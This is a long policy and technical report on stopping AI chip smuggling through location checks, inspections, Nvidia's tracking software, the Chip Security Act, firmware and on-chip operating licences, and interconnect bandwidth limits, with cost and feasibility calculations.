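Several landmarks can also expose a copied key. If two landmarks 4,000 km apart each receive a reply signed with the same chip's key within 10 milliseconds, at least two devices must be using that key, because no single place is close enough to both landmarks to reply that quickly.

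### What a smuggler can do with delay

The owner of a smuggled chip can slow its replies. Adding 10 milliseconds to a 10-millisecond round trip raises the maximum distance from 1,000 km to 2,000 km, which makes the result less precise. But to pass as being in Johor, a chip in Shanghai would have to shorten the round trip, and no signal can travel faster than light. Putting another computer near the landmark does not help either, because it cannot sign the random number itself, and if it forwards the number to Shanghai, the round trip takes as long as before.

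This check depends on the key staying inside the chip. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip could extract its key, which would let a computer in Johor answer for a chip in Shanghai. They propose identifying each GPU by small differences in its hardware instead. Their method re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small-scale tests.

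Allowing for signing time can also make the check easier to cheat. Suppose chips normally take 5 milliseconds to sign, and the landmark subtracts 5 milliseconds from every measurement. A smuggler who found a way to sign in 1 millisecond would gain 4 milliseconds, enough to make a chip appear 400 km closer than it is. Subtracting nothing prevents this, but adds 500 km to each estimate of how far away the chip could be.

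A fast reply is strong evidence that a chip is near the landmark, but a slow reply could mean either that the chip has moved or that the network is busy. Repeating the measurement and keeping the shortest time removes much of this uncertainty, because congestion can only lengthen a round trip. If every reply is slow or none arrives, someone has to investigate.

### Demonstrations and accuracy

Transformer and *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) both report that developers have demonstrated delay-based verification on Nvidia H100s. According to Transformer, the demonstration used Google's ordinary cloud servers as landmarks, so a working system may not need a purpose-built network. Transformer does not report how accurately the demonstration located the chips.

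The best available accuracy figure comes from general research on locating devices over the internet. An unsigned brief, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, draws on interviews with seven professors and cites a median error of under 100 km from a 2022 study by Katharina Kohls and colleagues. The error depends on how many landmarks are nearby. Such estimates rely on typical network delays, so a smuggler can distort them by adding delay, but the maximum distance calculated above would still hold.

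A location check accurate to within 100 km would be good enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but it would not show that somebody had moved a chip from an approved data centre in Johor to an unapproved one across town.

Published cost estimates for location verification are low, though they differ. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that a software-only system would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer reports another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. The first estimate presumably assumes far fewer landmarks or the use of existing servers. Even $12.5 million is 0.5% of the $2.5 billion in server purchases described in the Supermicro indictment.

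### Inspections and company declarations

The older way to check a chip's location is to send someone to look. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, an IAPS guide for policymakers, Avellar (2026) considers on-site inspections effective but too expensive for routine use, and recommends them for high-risk exports. In a cheaper version, an auditor directs a live video tour of the data centre, but the operator could stage the scene or fake the video with AI.

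A company can also declare that it still has all its chips. An American cloud company that runs its own data centre in Singapore has staff on site and much to lose in the United States if it lies, so its declaration is much more credible than one from a newly registered Malaysian distributor.

| Method | Cost | Intrusiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | High, because inspectors must travel and count | High, because outsiders enter the data centre | It covers one day, and an operator with notice can prepare |
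| Directed video tour | Lower | Moderate | The operator can stage or fake what the auditor sees |
| Company declaration | Low | Low | It is only as reliable as the company |
| Delay-based check | Low once the system exists | Low, because it gives a rough area and leaves customers' data unread | The chip must be switched on and connected, and its key must be secure |

In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, published a study of these methods by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. According to CSET's *export controls* page, they found that timed checks and physical inspections were the two best methods, and that timed checks were more cost-effective. CSET concludes that the most effective approach would probably be timed checks with a few inspections.

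Two of the smuggling cases described earlier show why the methods work better together. With regular timed checks, the 2,400 chips that passed inspection in Malaysia before going to China would have stopped confirming their location soon after someone unplugged them. The dummy servers that prosecutors describe in the Supermicro case might fool a visitor, but they have no secret key and could not sign a reply.

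Inspectors can check chips that are switched off or cut off from outside networks. Avellar points out that timed checks show little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. This is a serious gap because many smuggled chips change hands before anyone installs them. Avellar suggests using timed checks first, then sending an inspector or arranging a video tour if something looks wrong.

### Nvidia's tracking software

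Nvidia already has such a system, called Fleet Intelligence. When Nvidia revealed it in December 2025, it was optional software that data centre operators could install to monitor their GPUs. According to TRT World, an Nvidia official said at the time that the software would estimate a chip's location from delays in its communication with servers run by Nvidia. Nvidia planned to begin with its Blackwell chips and was looking for ways to include the older Ampere and Hopper generations. The H100 and H200 are Hopper chips.

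The software records each GPU's power use, temperature, hardware condition, configuration and network delay, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026). The GPU signs this information with a digital certificate that Nvidia builds into the chip during manufacture, and the software sends it to Nvidia to check. Much of the information is also useful to the operator, since overheating and faulty settings cost money.

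On 30 November 2026, the day before Huang's first appearance in Congress that week, Nvidia announced that it would make the software mandatory for some customers. *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the requirement applies outside the United States to "neoclouds", cloud companies whose main business is renting out GPUs. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* refers to "some" overseas providers, so the requirement may not cover all of them. The records will support audits by BIS. Nvidia also said it would keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to check that the chips were still there.

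Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs at the time of the announcement. For comparison, Epoch AI's median estimate is that computing power equivalent to 660,000 H100s was smuggled to China through 2025. Installation was voluntary before the announcement, so the covered GPUs probably belong mostly to operators with nothing to hide.

Neoclouds are a sensible place to start, since they can both resell chips and rent them to restricted companies. But focusing on them would miss distributors that never plan to run the chips, and Huang blamed buyers further down the chain. An operator can also leave the software off, and Nvidia would then have to notice that a group of chips it had sold was missing from its records and ask the buyer about it. This is easier if Nvidia knows which buyer got which chips. IAPS recommends combining timed checks with a central chip registry for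 a similar reason.

The requirement is Nvidia's own policy, so Nvidia can change it. It does not apply to chips from AMD or any other supplier.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make some form of checking compulsory for every supplier that exports advanced AI chips from the United States. Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster were among the members who introduced it in the House in May 2025, alongside Senator Cotton's bill. In June 2026 Huizenga proposed adding it to the annual defence bill. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would have the Secretary of Commerce require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-centre chips within a year of the Act becoming law. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo or any other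 country the Secretary names.

Suppliers would not necessarily have to use timed checks. The definition of a chip security mechanism includes:

- periodic inspections or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
- periodic declarations that all the chips are accounted for, from an American-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another organisation that the Secretary considers reliable;
- timed checks with a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware;
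- any other method that the Secretary finds can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

The Secretary may require different methods for different regions and companies. An American cloud company could therefore vouch for its own data centres abroad if it can show that it securely controls the operation, repair and disposal of the chips. A less trusted buyer might face timed checks. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Act, says that allowing inspections protects data centres that operate offline.

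The amendment also allows the Secretary to keep a record of each chip's location and current user, and to require suppliers and distributors to provide that information. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund has argued that fears of surveillance are unfounded because companies would hold the location data and tell the government only if they had credible evidence of a problem. A system of timed checks may normally work that way, but the amendment also allows the government to hold the data itself.

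The amendment does not direct the Secretary to require physical changes to hardware, a kill switch (which would disable a chip remotely), or geofencing (which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area). It also does not prohibit such requirements, because it leaves the Secretary's other enforcement powers intact.

The duty would apply when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. The Act would not cover a chip already running abroad unless the chip moved or, on BIS's broad reading of "transfer", its user or use changed. The Secretary could waive the requirements if they burdened American competitiveness too much, conflicted with national security and left competing foreign chips uncontrolled. Congress would get 30 days' notice and the analysis behind the decision.

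### How the Act changed

The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (15 July 2025) shows the original wording together with proposed changes. Most of these changes loosened the Act's requirements, and later versions loosened them further.

| Subject | May 2025 version | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first mechanisms | 180 days | One year |
| Basic duty | Fit chips with mechanisms that verify location | Secure chips with a mechanism that can show diversion to a destination of concern |
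| Reports to BIS | Licence holders must report credible information about a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | Commerce may require a report when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern |
| Stronger mechanisms later | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |

The original duty to report a wrong user would have applied even if the chip had never left the approved country, but the June 2026 reporting provision covers only diversion to a destination of concern. The July 2025 draft also deleted a requirement to study ways of checking what a chip is computing.

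The June 2026 amendment to the Chip Security Act weakened two requirements. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would have required verification "to the maximum extent practicable", and its final rule had to include a duty to report failed checks. The amendment requires verification only to the extent that the Commerce Department itself recommends, and it makes the reporting duty optional. A Commerce Secretary who disliked the Act could comply with it and still require little of suppliers.

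Rehman, who describes herself as having no legal experience, makes two criticisms that are easy to check against the text. The Act calls for "periodic" inspections but does not require them to be unannounced, so an operator might have time to bring borrowed chips onto the site or move incriminating ones away. She also considers the deadlines too long. If the June wording became law in late December 2026, Commerce would have to report to Congress on possible mechanisms in July 2027 and propose regulations in September. Suppliers might not need a mechanism until December 2027. Stronger mechanisms could take until the end of 2030, because Commerce would have two years to assess them and another two to impose them.

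### Whether suppliers can do it

The Act's sponsors said in 2025 that the necessary technology already existed, but the semiconductor industry disagreed. That July, Transformer reports, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), TechNet and other trade groups wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee about what they called "burdensome" tracking requirements and asked for a technical feasibility review before any legislation. In March 2026 the SIA, which counts Nvidia among its members, opposed the bill, saying its requirements were new, untested and potentially infeasible.

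Foster, an Illinois Democrat, says Nvidia was more positive in private. According to Infobae, which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review, he said Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that of course they could do it, but never put this in writing. Nvidia has not confirmed the conversation, and Foster is one of the bill's sponsors, so his account alone is weak evidence.

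What Nvidia has built is better evidence. James Petrie, a computer security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that Nvidia's documents show its processors already contain the key needed for location checks. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Nvidia would only need to issue a firmware update to let landmarks communicate with a chip. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence now does much of what the Act calls for.

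Suppliers therefore appear able to locate chips whose owners cooperate. The industry's objection is stronger for owners who do not cooperate. Fleet Intelligence was optional for its first year, and neither its wide use nor the H100 demonstration shows whether the checks would withstand a well-funded smuggler. However, the Act requires techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day it becomes law, not unbeatable ones, and the Secretary can fall back on inspections and company declarations.

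### Progress through the defence bill

Every year Congress considers the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defence policy. Lawmakers often attach other bills to it because it nearly always passes. The House approved its version on 22 July 2026 by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The Senate was still stalled after a vote to begin debate failed on 14 July. Whether the final package would include the Chip Security Act then depended on negotiations between leaders of the two chambers.

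Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker who had to agree to the package. Eastland reported for Bloomberg that he did so on 3 December, shortly before Huang testified to his committee. Her anonymous sources said that the Chip Security Act and two related bills had undergone "minimal changes". With Scott's agreement, the Act was very likely to become law, but on 4 December the final text had not come out and both chambers still had to pass the package. Small changes to the wording could matter a great deal, because so much in the Act depends on "may" and "shall".

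### The right place and the wrong user

Even a perfect location check would not catch an operator in Johor that breaks the November 2026 rule on remote access by renting its chips to a company in Beijing. Location records could help an investigator count the operator's chips, but only customer accounts and contracts would show who was using them.

Eastland reports that the AI Overwatch Act, a separate bill in Congress that was also cleared for the defence package, includes provisions on Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centres.

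The other limitation is that a failed check would leave the chips working as well as before. Under the June 2026 text, the company responsible would have a reasonable time to repair the mechanism or find out what went wrong, and might then have to report the failure to BIS. If the chips were already in China, American officials could not simply go and collect them. Avellar says more generally that these methods detect violations and need investigations and penalties to back them up.

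Early detection can still reduce smuggling. BIS could question a buyer within days of the first missed check, while the company still existed, and Nvidia could refuse it a second shipment. AI Frontiers argues that even an imperfect system raises a smuggler's risk of being caught. Early detection works best against buyers who want more chips. Refusing later orders would not affect a shell company that bought all its chips in one batch and then dissolved, which is why Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before they could operate.

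## Chips that need a licence to keep running

A chip that needs an operating licence stops working unless someone keeps renewing the licence. The licence is a small signed file that the chip reads, and it is separate from the export licence that BIS grants to a seller. Researchers often call this offline licensing, because the chip can check the file without an internet connection.

Stopping by default matters because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a smuggled chip. Its location is unknown, and its new owner can disconnect it from outside networks. If the chip needs regular permission to keep running, a regulator can disable it by not renewing that permission. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the handle a train driver has to hold to keep the train moving.

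### The licence, the meter and the halt

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the three parts of such a scheme. The licence states how much work a chip may do. A meter in the chip counts the work. When the count reaches the allowance, a throttling action stops or slows the chip until a new licence arrives.

The regulator signs each licence to prevent forgery, and the chip checks the signature, which is the reverse of the roles in a location check. The chip needs only the regulator's public key to do this, and someone who extracts that key from the chip still cannot forge a licence.

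Stopping the chip completely is simple, but *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) calls this too drastic for many threats because it also interrupts other work on the same system.

### A licence check in firmware

The most detailed design for existing chips comes from James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, proposes adding the licence check to a chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls its basic functions. It would work as follows:

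1. Secure boot: when the power comes on, a security component checks that the manufacturer signed the firmware. Altered firmware does not start.
2. Search: the firmware looks for a licence in the chip's permanent memory.
3. Check: the licence must name this particular chip, carry a higher number than any licence the chip has already used, and state a sensible allowance. Its signature must match the regulator's public key.
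4. Load: if the licence passes, the chip permanently records the licence number and adds the allowance to its meter. If no licence passes, the chip displays an error and does no computation.
5. Count: the meter falls by one with each tick of the chip's clock.
6. Halt: when the meter reaches zero, the chip stops and goes back to step 2.

Suppose a chip has used licences 1 to 12. Its owner can load licence 13 once, but loading it again fails because 13 is no longer higher than the last number on record. Copying it to another chip also fails, because the licence names the first chip.

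An owner could also try to install older firmware that predates the licence check. Secure boot alone would accept it, because the manufacturer signed it. Rollback protection prevents this by storing a minimum version number that can go up but not down. It doesn't force owners to update, though, so if the manufacturer releases firmware with a flaw in the licence check, an owner who never installs the correction can exploit the flaw indefinitely.

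The record of used licences needs similar protection, since an owner who could restore an earlier copy of it could use the same licence again. Petrie suggests using tiny fuses in the chip, which cannot be reset once blown. A chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence uses one, 100 fuses would last just over three months with daily licences and about eight years with 30-day licences.

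Restarts shorten that time because Petrie's chip loses the rest of its current licence when it is switched off. Saving the remaining balance would require rewritable memory that the owner cannot alter. A chip that restarts every week would need a new licence every week, even if each one allowed 30 days of work, and 100 fuses would last less than two years. For chips without suitable memory, Petrie proposes that each one send a fresh random number to the regulator whenever it starts and wait for a signed reply. The chip then doesn't need to record old licences, but it does need the regulator to respond after every restart.

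According to Nvidia's public documents, the H100 has secure boot and rollback protection. Petrie infers that the chip has the main features the design needs, although he could not tell how much secure memory is free. He roughly estimates that developers could produce a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six. Only Nvidia could release the firmware, because the chip will not run firmware without Nvidia's signature.

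Petrie made those estimates in 2024 without access to the chips' internal designs. Ansari (2026) reviewed twenty proposed mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and placed on-chip metering among those that were technically plausible but lacked working prototypes. The individual security features in Petrie's design are common, but that is weaker evidence that the whole design is secure than a licensed GPU surviving a serious attack would be.

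### What clock cycles measure

A chip's clock is a regular electrical signal that keeps its circuits in step, and each tick is a cycle. A chip at 1.7 gigahertz goes through 1.7 billion cycles a second. The allowance for a given period is therefore:

allowance in cycles = cycles per second × seconds of running time

A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles per second would need a licence for about 4.4 × 10^15 cycles to run for 30 days (2,592,000 seconds). The sample licence in Petrie's paper allows 10^15 cycles, which would last a little under seven days at the same speed.

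Petrie chose cycles because they closely track how long a chip has been running, which makes the rules easy to write. His design only has to turn a chip on or off, and every AI chip can count cycles. Chips also tend to have several clocks. If their counts disagree, the chip can treat this as a sign of tampering and discard the rest of its allowance.

Cycles are a poor measure of useful work, however. At its advertised speed, an H200 performs more than half a million 16-bit operations in one cycle, but a cycle spent waiting for data uses as much of the allowance. O'Gara and colleagues describe cycles as an effective proxy for the number of operations in training, which is reasonable if the chips are always busy but less so if they often wait.

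During a training run, chips can perform far fewer operations than their licences allow. Suppose an operator has 1,000 H200s with 30-day licences. At about 989 trillion operations per second each, the chips could perform up to 2.6 × 10^24 operations before the licences expire. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The operator could reach that total with four licences per chip at full speed but would need ten at 40% of full speed, so a regulator that saw only the licences could not tell when the operator had reached it.

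An owner can sometimes get more work out of each clock cycle by slowing the processor. Halving the clock speed makes a 30-day allowance last 60 days, but calculations take about twice as long if the arithmetic circuits are the bottleneck. When a language model writes text, however, the chip often spends much of its time fetching data from memory, which runs on a separate clock. Lowering the processor's clock might then slow the work only a little, so the owner would get more text out of the same licence.

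The alternatives include measuring the number of arithmetic operations, the data moved to and from memory, the data sent to other chips, or the energy used. Each measures some kinds of work better than others. For example, counting arithmetic operations would suit training better than running a model limited by memory. H100s already have counters for several of these quantities, but Ansari considers them weak protection against a hostile owner because they are meant for finding faults and firmware can access them.

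### How long a licence should last

A lawful owner needs the next licence before the current one runs out, because otherwise a brief fault at the regulator would stop the chips. Keeping a spare licence in each chip guards against this, but if the owner sells the chips to a smuggler, the smuggler gets the spares too.

Suppose an operator in Johor has 1,000 chips, each running on a 30-day licence and holding one spare licence, and secretly ships them to Shanghai. Under Petrie's firmware design, unplugging a chip destroys what is left of its current licence, so each chip arrives with only the spare. If the regulator stops all renewals, each chip can run in Shanghai for 30 days.

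If chips had seven-day licences, an unlawful owner could run them for only a week without a renewal. But a lawful owner who received no renewals for two weeks would also have to stop. If that owner had 1,000 chips that normally earned $2 an hour each, every week without licences would cost $336,000.

The table gives the result for several lengths, assuming that the chip runs continuously at 1.7 gigahertz and always has one spare.

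| Licence length | Allowance in cycles | Licences in five years | Time a diverted chip could run on its spare | Delay in renewals that a lawful owner could survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.5 × 10^14 | 1,826 | 1 day | 1 to 2 days |
| 7 days | 1.0 × 10^15 | 261 | 7 days | 7 to 14 days |
| 30 days | 4.4 × 10^15 | 61 | 30 days | 30 to 60 days |
| 90 days | 1.3 × 10^16 | 20 | 90 days | 90 to 180 days |

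How long the owner's chips can run without a renewal depends on whether the delay begins just after the current licence starts or just before it ends. Power cuts shorten this time. If the data centre loses power after renewals have stopped, every chip forfeits its current licence and starts on its spare. A second power cut would leave the chips without a licence, even though their owner had broken no rule.

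The limit on the diverted chips takes effect only when the regulator stops renewing their licences. If nobody notices that the chips have left Johor, their former operator can keep applying for licences and email the files to Shanghai. Petrie says that a smuggler would have to make such false applications. A random inspection could expose the deception, and the regulator would then refuse further licences for the missing chips.

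A regulator could close much of this gap by renewing a licence only if the chip had just passed a timed location check. The chips in Shanghai would then fail the check at their next renewal.

Owners might also hoard licences. If the regulator issued one every 30 days but a chip spent half its time switched off, unused licences would pile up. Petrie proposes requiring the chip to attest to which licences it has used before the regulator issues more.

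Hoarding licences would matter most if governments wanted to stop many chips at once. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes operating licences among the tools for a worldwide pause in training the most powerful models. If each chip had a 90-day licence and one spare, some could keep running for almost six months after a decision to pause. Daily licences would cut that to two days, but a failure in the licensing system could then stop the world's licensed AI chips almost as quickly as a deliberate pause.

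### Thousands of off-switches in one chip

The firmware design depends on a few components, and an attacker who defeats one of them may be able to use the whole chip without a licence. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) tries to remove this weakness by putting thousands of small security blocks among the circuits that do the computing. Each block checks its own licence and controls a simple but necessary function, such as adding numbers or directing data to the right part of the chip.

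When the chip starts, every block has an allowance of zero and generates a 128-bit random number. The chip collects these numbers and sends them to whoever authorises its use, who signs a licence for each one. A block accepts a licence only if it matches the number that the block has just generated. The licence adds to the block's allowance, which then falls with each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops performing its function.

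The random numbers remove the need for a permanent record of used licences, because an old licence doesn't match the current number. They also appear to prevent a smuggler from taking spare licences to a new site, because the blocks' allowances disappear when the chip is unplugged and any licence obtained earlier would match an earlier random number. Lawful owners could not keep spares either, so they would have to contact the authoriser to restart after a power cut. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup if the network fails.

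Many blocks are harder to defeat than one because each attack risks failing or damaging the chip. Suppose an attacker can bypass any given block 99.9% of the time. A single block would almost never stop that attacker, but with 10,000 blocks, the attacker would fully unlock only about one chip in 22,000 (a probability of 0.999^10,000).

This calculation assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently and that a single working block is enough to make the chip useless. Petrie is not entirely consistent about the second assumption, writing in one place that an attacker must defeat every block and in another that they must defeat the majority. The number they would have to defeat would depend on the chip's layout. Manufacturers already sell chips with a few faulty units switched off, so an attacker might similarly be able to avoid some of the locked circuits. Petrie says auditors should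 check that every path through the chip passes several blocks.

The first assumption would fail if all the blocks had the same error in their signature check, because one attack could then unlock them all. A stolen signing key would also unlock them all, without any need to touch the hardware. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several types of block, including one that uses a different form of encryption and one that uses none.

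The type without encryption stores 10,000 secret bits that the authoriser also knows. Each licence reveals 50 of them, chosen by the block's random number. After 100 monthly licences, an eavesdropper would know at most half of the secret and would have to guess about 25 of the 50 bits in the next licence. Trying every combination would take roughly 34 million attempts, or about a year if the block allows one per second.

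The estimated chip area needed is small. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. Petrie rounds this up to 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would therefore contain 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. The estimate does not cover the work of fitting the blocks into the layout and wiring them up.

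Petrie supports the design with calculations and existing components. Other engineers have built compact signature circuits and random number generators, but he does not report a chip that combines thousands of them with working AI circuits. Tests of such a chip would have to show that the blocks do not slow it down, that faults in them do not lock out lawful owners, and that attackers cannot isolate them. Ansari notes that the blocks would be physically exposed across the chip, with no single protective boundary around them.

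The exchange of random numbers may worry owners who keep their data centres disconnected for security. Petrie acknowledges that owners may fear leaks, and puts the outgoing data at about 10 kilobytes per chip. The amount depends on the number of blocks, so 10,000 blocks each sending a 16-byte number would send 160 kilobytes.

Firmware could work on chips that customers already own, if they install it, but embedded blocks have to be built into new chips. The firmware version could therefore come first, and regulators could keep much of the approval process when they moved to the stronger, embedded version.

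### Intel's paid processor features

Companies have already sold processors with functions that depend on a licence. The clearest example is Intel On Demand, which Intel offered for its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors. Customers could pay once or according to use for certain features, including circuits that speed up encryption and moving data.

Activation worked much like the first steps of Petrie's design. According to Lenovo's *Enable Intel On Demand*, an administrator looked up the processor's identification number, downloaded an activation key and uploaded it through the server's ordinary management software. The processor then switched on the feature.

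This shows that a manufacturer can ship working hardware with some circuits locked, issue keys for individual processors and let customers install them without special equipment. It is much weaker evidence that the lock would hold against a smuggler. A Xeon was still useful without an activation key, so a customer would have gained only an optional feature by cheating. Someone with 1,000 smuggled H100s would have far more reason to pay for an attack. A one-off activation is also much easier to administer than a licence that thousands of chips must renew every month.

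Intel seems to have abandoned the scheme. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that Intel archived the supporting software in November 2025 and removed most of the documents from its website. Customers had objected to paying again for circuits already in the processors they had bought. TechRadar describes a similar reaction to an earlier Intel programme, which sold codes to unlock extra memory and processing features on a single processor model.

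These failures are weak evidence that a legal requirement would fail, because customers could decline Intel's offer and a government would not need its scheme to be popular. But they suggest that buyers would value a chip less if somebody else could switch it off, especially if a rival sold one that needed no licence.

### Foster's proposal

US lawmaker Bill Foster has wanted to combine location checks with operating licences since at least May 2025. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) reported that he planned a bill directing US regulators to write rules that would require chip tracking and prevent chips from starting up without a proper licence under export controls. Reuters described preventing startup as more technologically complex than tracking. The Chip Security Act that followed concentrated on location.

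The stricter bill that Foster plans for 2027 would require each advanced GPU to verify its licence before it could connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

He had apparently not published a text by 4 December 2026, and the short description could mean several things. If a chip had to verify its licence only when it started or joined a network, a smuggler who kept it running might not need another licence. A metered licence like Petrie's would eventually stop the chip even if it was kept running. The description also leaves out how long a licence would last, whether the rule would cover chips inside the United States, and what would happen to the millions of chips already sold.

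Nvidia's reported private assurance to Foster concerned tracking, so it is not evidence that Nvidia could readily build a licence check.

### What a licence does not distinguish

A meter counts cycles the same way whatever the chip is calculating. The 4.4 × 10^15 cycles in a 30-day licence could go towards forecasting the weather, recommending films or training a model to find software vulnerabilities. A regulator could include a question about the purpose in Petrie's application form, but the chip would not check the answer.

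The chip also does not check who is using it. The operator in Johor could have valid licences for all 1,000 of its chips, keep them at the approved site and rent them to a company in Beijing. The chips would keep running normally unless the regulator learned of the rental and refused to renew the licences, which it could do without sending anyone to Malaysia.

The regulator would also find it hard to cut off one customer without affecting others. Suppose the Beijing company used 800 of the chips and a Malaysian hospital used the other 200. The regulator could withhold licences from the 800 only if it knew which chips they were, and even then the operator could move the Beijing company's work to the hospital's chips. Withholding all 1,000 licences would prevent that, but would also cut off the hospital.

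Petrie suggests that future security blocks might accept licences for particular models or approved types of work. These licences would require the chip to identify what it was running, and he leaves their design to later research.

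## Limits on speed and on links between chips

Slowing the Johor operator's chips, or the links between them, would harm the Malaysian hospital less than withholding every licence. The hospital could keep its most urgent work going while investigators found out who was using the other chips.

A partial limit is also useful when the evidence is uncertain. Suppose 1,000 chips in Johor miss a location check, and the regulator can't tell whether they are on their way to Shanghai or a cable has broken. At the earlier rate of $2 an hour per chip, running at half speed would cost a lawful owner about $168,000 a week, half the cost of a complete stop. The regulator could start with a mild slowdown and slow the chips further if the owner had no good explanation. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* similarly argues for matching the response to how uncertain the threat is.

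A mild limit, however, does little if the chips really are in Shanghai. At half speed they can still finish the same calculation in twice the time, or their owner can buy more chips to make up the difference. Some proposals therefore leave each chip's speed alone and limit something that the most worrying work depends on, such as the fast links that let thousands of chips work together to train very large models.

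### Fixed sets of chips

A fixed set design groups chips into pods, with fast links inside each pod and only slow links to anything outside. Each pod can run models and train smaller ones, but training a very large model across many pods should be impractically slow. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues proposed the idea in 2024. As O'Gara and colleagues describe it, each chip is authorised to connect only to the other chips in its pod. A protected security component certifies the connections, and the chips stop working if they detect altered firmware or an extra chip.

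A more flexible version replaces the fixed pod with an adjustable cap on how many chips may connect. Each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks the identity of any other chip before exchanging data with it. A regulator sets the cap and could raise it for an owner with permission to do a large training run. If the regulator lowers the cap, the chips cut off the excess connections. O'Gara and colleagues leave open whether a regulator could change the cap remotely without also giving attackers an easy way to change it.

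Repairs are a problem for both versions, especially the fixed pod. Chips in large clusters fail regularly, so a pod that accepts no new chips gradually shrinks. If a pod can accept new chips, it needs a reliable way to tell replacements from additions.

It is also unclear which equipment should enforce the limit. Management software has information about the whole cluster, but the cluster's owner may be able to tamper with it. A chip or network switch may be harder to alter, but it only has information about its own connections. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting everything that leaves a chip and giving the keys only to the permitted number of chips. The H100 already has circuits that encrypt traffic between it and the server's main processor, but its faster links to other GPUs would probably need such circuits too.

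A government could act sooner by regulating data centres instead of chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest requiring slower cables or physically separated pods. This works with existing chips, but it would need inspectors or cameras to check that nobody reconnected the pods later. Ansari considers these limits achievable in the near term and the chip-level version speculative.

Governments could also make fixed sets a condition of sale. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, proposes expanding export controls only for less secure chips. It lists fixed sets and bandwidth limits among the features that could make a chip secure enough to avoid the expanded controls.

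### How a slow link delays training

In a common way of training across several pods, each pod holds a full copy of the model and works on different data. After every step, the pods exchange the changes they have calculated for the model's weights and apply the average, which keeps the copies identical. The time this takes depends on the size of the update and the bandwidth of the links:

time to send an update = size of the update ÷ bandwidth out of the pod

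Suppose a model has 70 billion weights and each update uses two bytes per weight, or 140 gigabytes (GB) in total. The operator has 16 pods of 64 H100s, or 1,024 chips. They calculate for 4 seconds between exchanges, which is roughly long enough to process 4 million tokens (the words and word fragments that language models work with) at 40% of full speed. The table covers the case in which the averages return while the updates are going out.

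| Bandwidth out of each pod | Time to send 140 GB | Time per step | Time for 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,200 GB per second (50 for each chip) | 0.04 seconds | 4.04 seconds | 4.7 days |
| 64 GB per second (1 for each chip) | 2.2 seconds | 6.2 seconds | 7.2 days |
| 12.5 GB per second | 11.2 seconds | 15.2 seconds | 17.6 days |
| 1 GB per second | 140 seconds | 144 seconds | 167 days |

The top row represents a fast data-centre network. The third row is 100 gigabits per second, the networking speed that a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, used to identify large clusters for reporting. Engineers can have chips send some of the data while they are still calculating, which could remove part of the shorter delays.

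The two rows with a limit of 1 GB per second differ in whether the chips share that limit. According to Ansari, the figure comes from a proposal linked to BIS's request for comment and would apply to communication between chips outside a pod. If all 64 chips share 1 GB per second, training takes about 36 times as long. If each chip gets its own 1 GB per second, the chips can send different parts of the update at once, and training takes only about 50% longer. With a larger pod, a per-chip limit would slow training even less.

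Ansari found no published analysis of what bandwidth limit would prevent the largest training runs while allowing legitimate high-performance computing. O'Gara and colleagues also list the right pod size as an open question.

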